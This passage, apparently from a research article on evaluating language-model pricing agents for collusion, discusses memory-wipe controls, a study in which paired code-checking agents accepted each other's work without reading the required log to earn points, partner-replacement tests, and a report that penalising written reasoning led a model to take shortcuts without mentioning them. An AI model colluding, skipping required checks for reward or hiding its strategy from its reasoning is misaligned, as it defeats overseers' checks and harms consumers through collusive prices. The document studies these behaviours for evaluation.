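Deleting the history from the prompt is the obvious no-memory control, but it also removes the agent's information about demand. Fish and colleagues tested a single GPT-4 firm with no competitor. It found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes after each period, even though it still had access to past prices and profits. A price change after a memory wipe may therefore just mean that the agent has become worse at pricing.

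One way around this is to delete the agent's notes and shuffle the rows of the price history in every period. The agent could still estimate demand from the data, but it couldn't tell which prices its rival charged most recently, so it couldn't punish a recent price cut.

The most detailed results on memory and partner replacement come from a different task, in which pairs of agents checked each other's work on computer code (Cahyono, 2026, *Sticky Collusion*). The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log was always too long for the message channel. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting without the log usually earned points. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted without the complete log. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history, collecting 15 histories for each of three models,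 and then resumed them with one thing changed.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Rewards stop, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stop, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted. Deleting one part of the memory often did not remove the behaviour, because the rest of the record still showed it. Similarly, an agent's notes in a pricing test could still contain a threat after the evaluator hides the past prices.

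Cahyono then replaced one agent with a fresh copy that had no memory. With rewards stopped, the remaining agent still accepted 73, 99 and 56 percent of its partner's work in the three models, but the new agent never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded. With rewards running, mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. These agents carried a habit over to new partners far better than rematched Q-learning agents did.

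This seems unlikely to transfer to pricing, because accepting a partner's work is a simple habit that needs no agreement on a price and no response to cheating. Cahyono also tried the replacement test in a small pricing pilot with GPT-6-Luna, where three of five markets reached collusive prices. When both firms stayed, prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 later periods. When one firm was replaced, they did so in 9 of 30, but the new firms ended the collusion by opening far above the monopoly price. Before replacing a partner, an evaluator should therefore check what a fresh agent charges on its own.

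### Written reasoning as evidence

A Q-learning table determines the agent's next price, so the table shows the agent's policy. A language model's written reasoning is just another output alongside the price, and the two often disagree. In Lee's experiment, half of the all-DeepSeek runs settled near the Nash price, yet the agents wrote that they were colluding tacitly. The Gemini firms stuck at a price of 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Tran and Yu found mentions of price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of the open models' responses, but none of those models retaliated. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and 46 percent of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation.

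Notes that go into the next prompt deserve more weight than reasoning that the program discards, because they are part of the input the agent acts on. Fish and colleagues tested the effect of such notes by going back to early periods of their GPT-4 runs and replacing the agent's plans. Inserting sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain the difference in price.

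This shows that the plans influence prices, though only by about 4 cents. It doesn't show that the rival would start a price war. Fish and colleagues changed the plans only in periods 2 to 13, so it also doesn't show that worry about a price war kept prices high later in the run. An evaluator can use the notes to choose which deviations to force, but the response to those deviations is better evidence than the notes.

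The absence of a strategy from the written reasoning is even weaker evidence, particularly if training has penalised what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A pricing agent trained in a similar way could stop writing about punishment but still punish every undercut.
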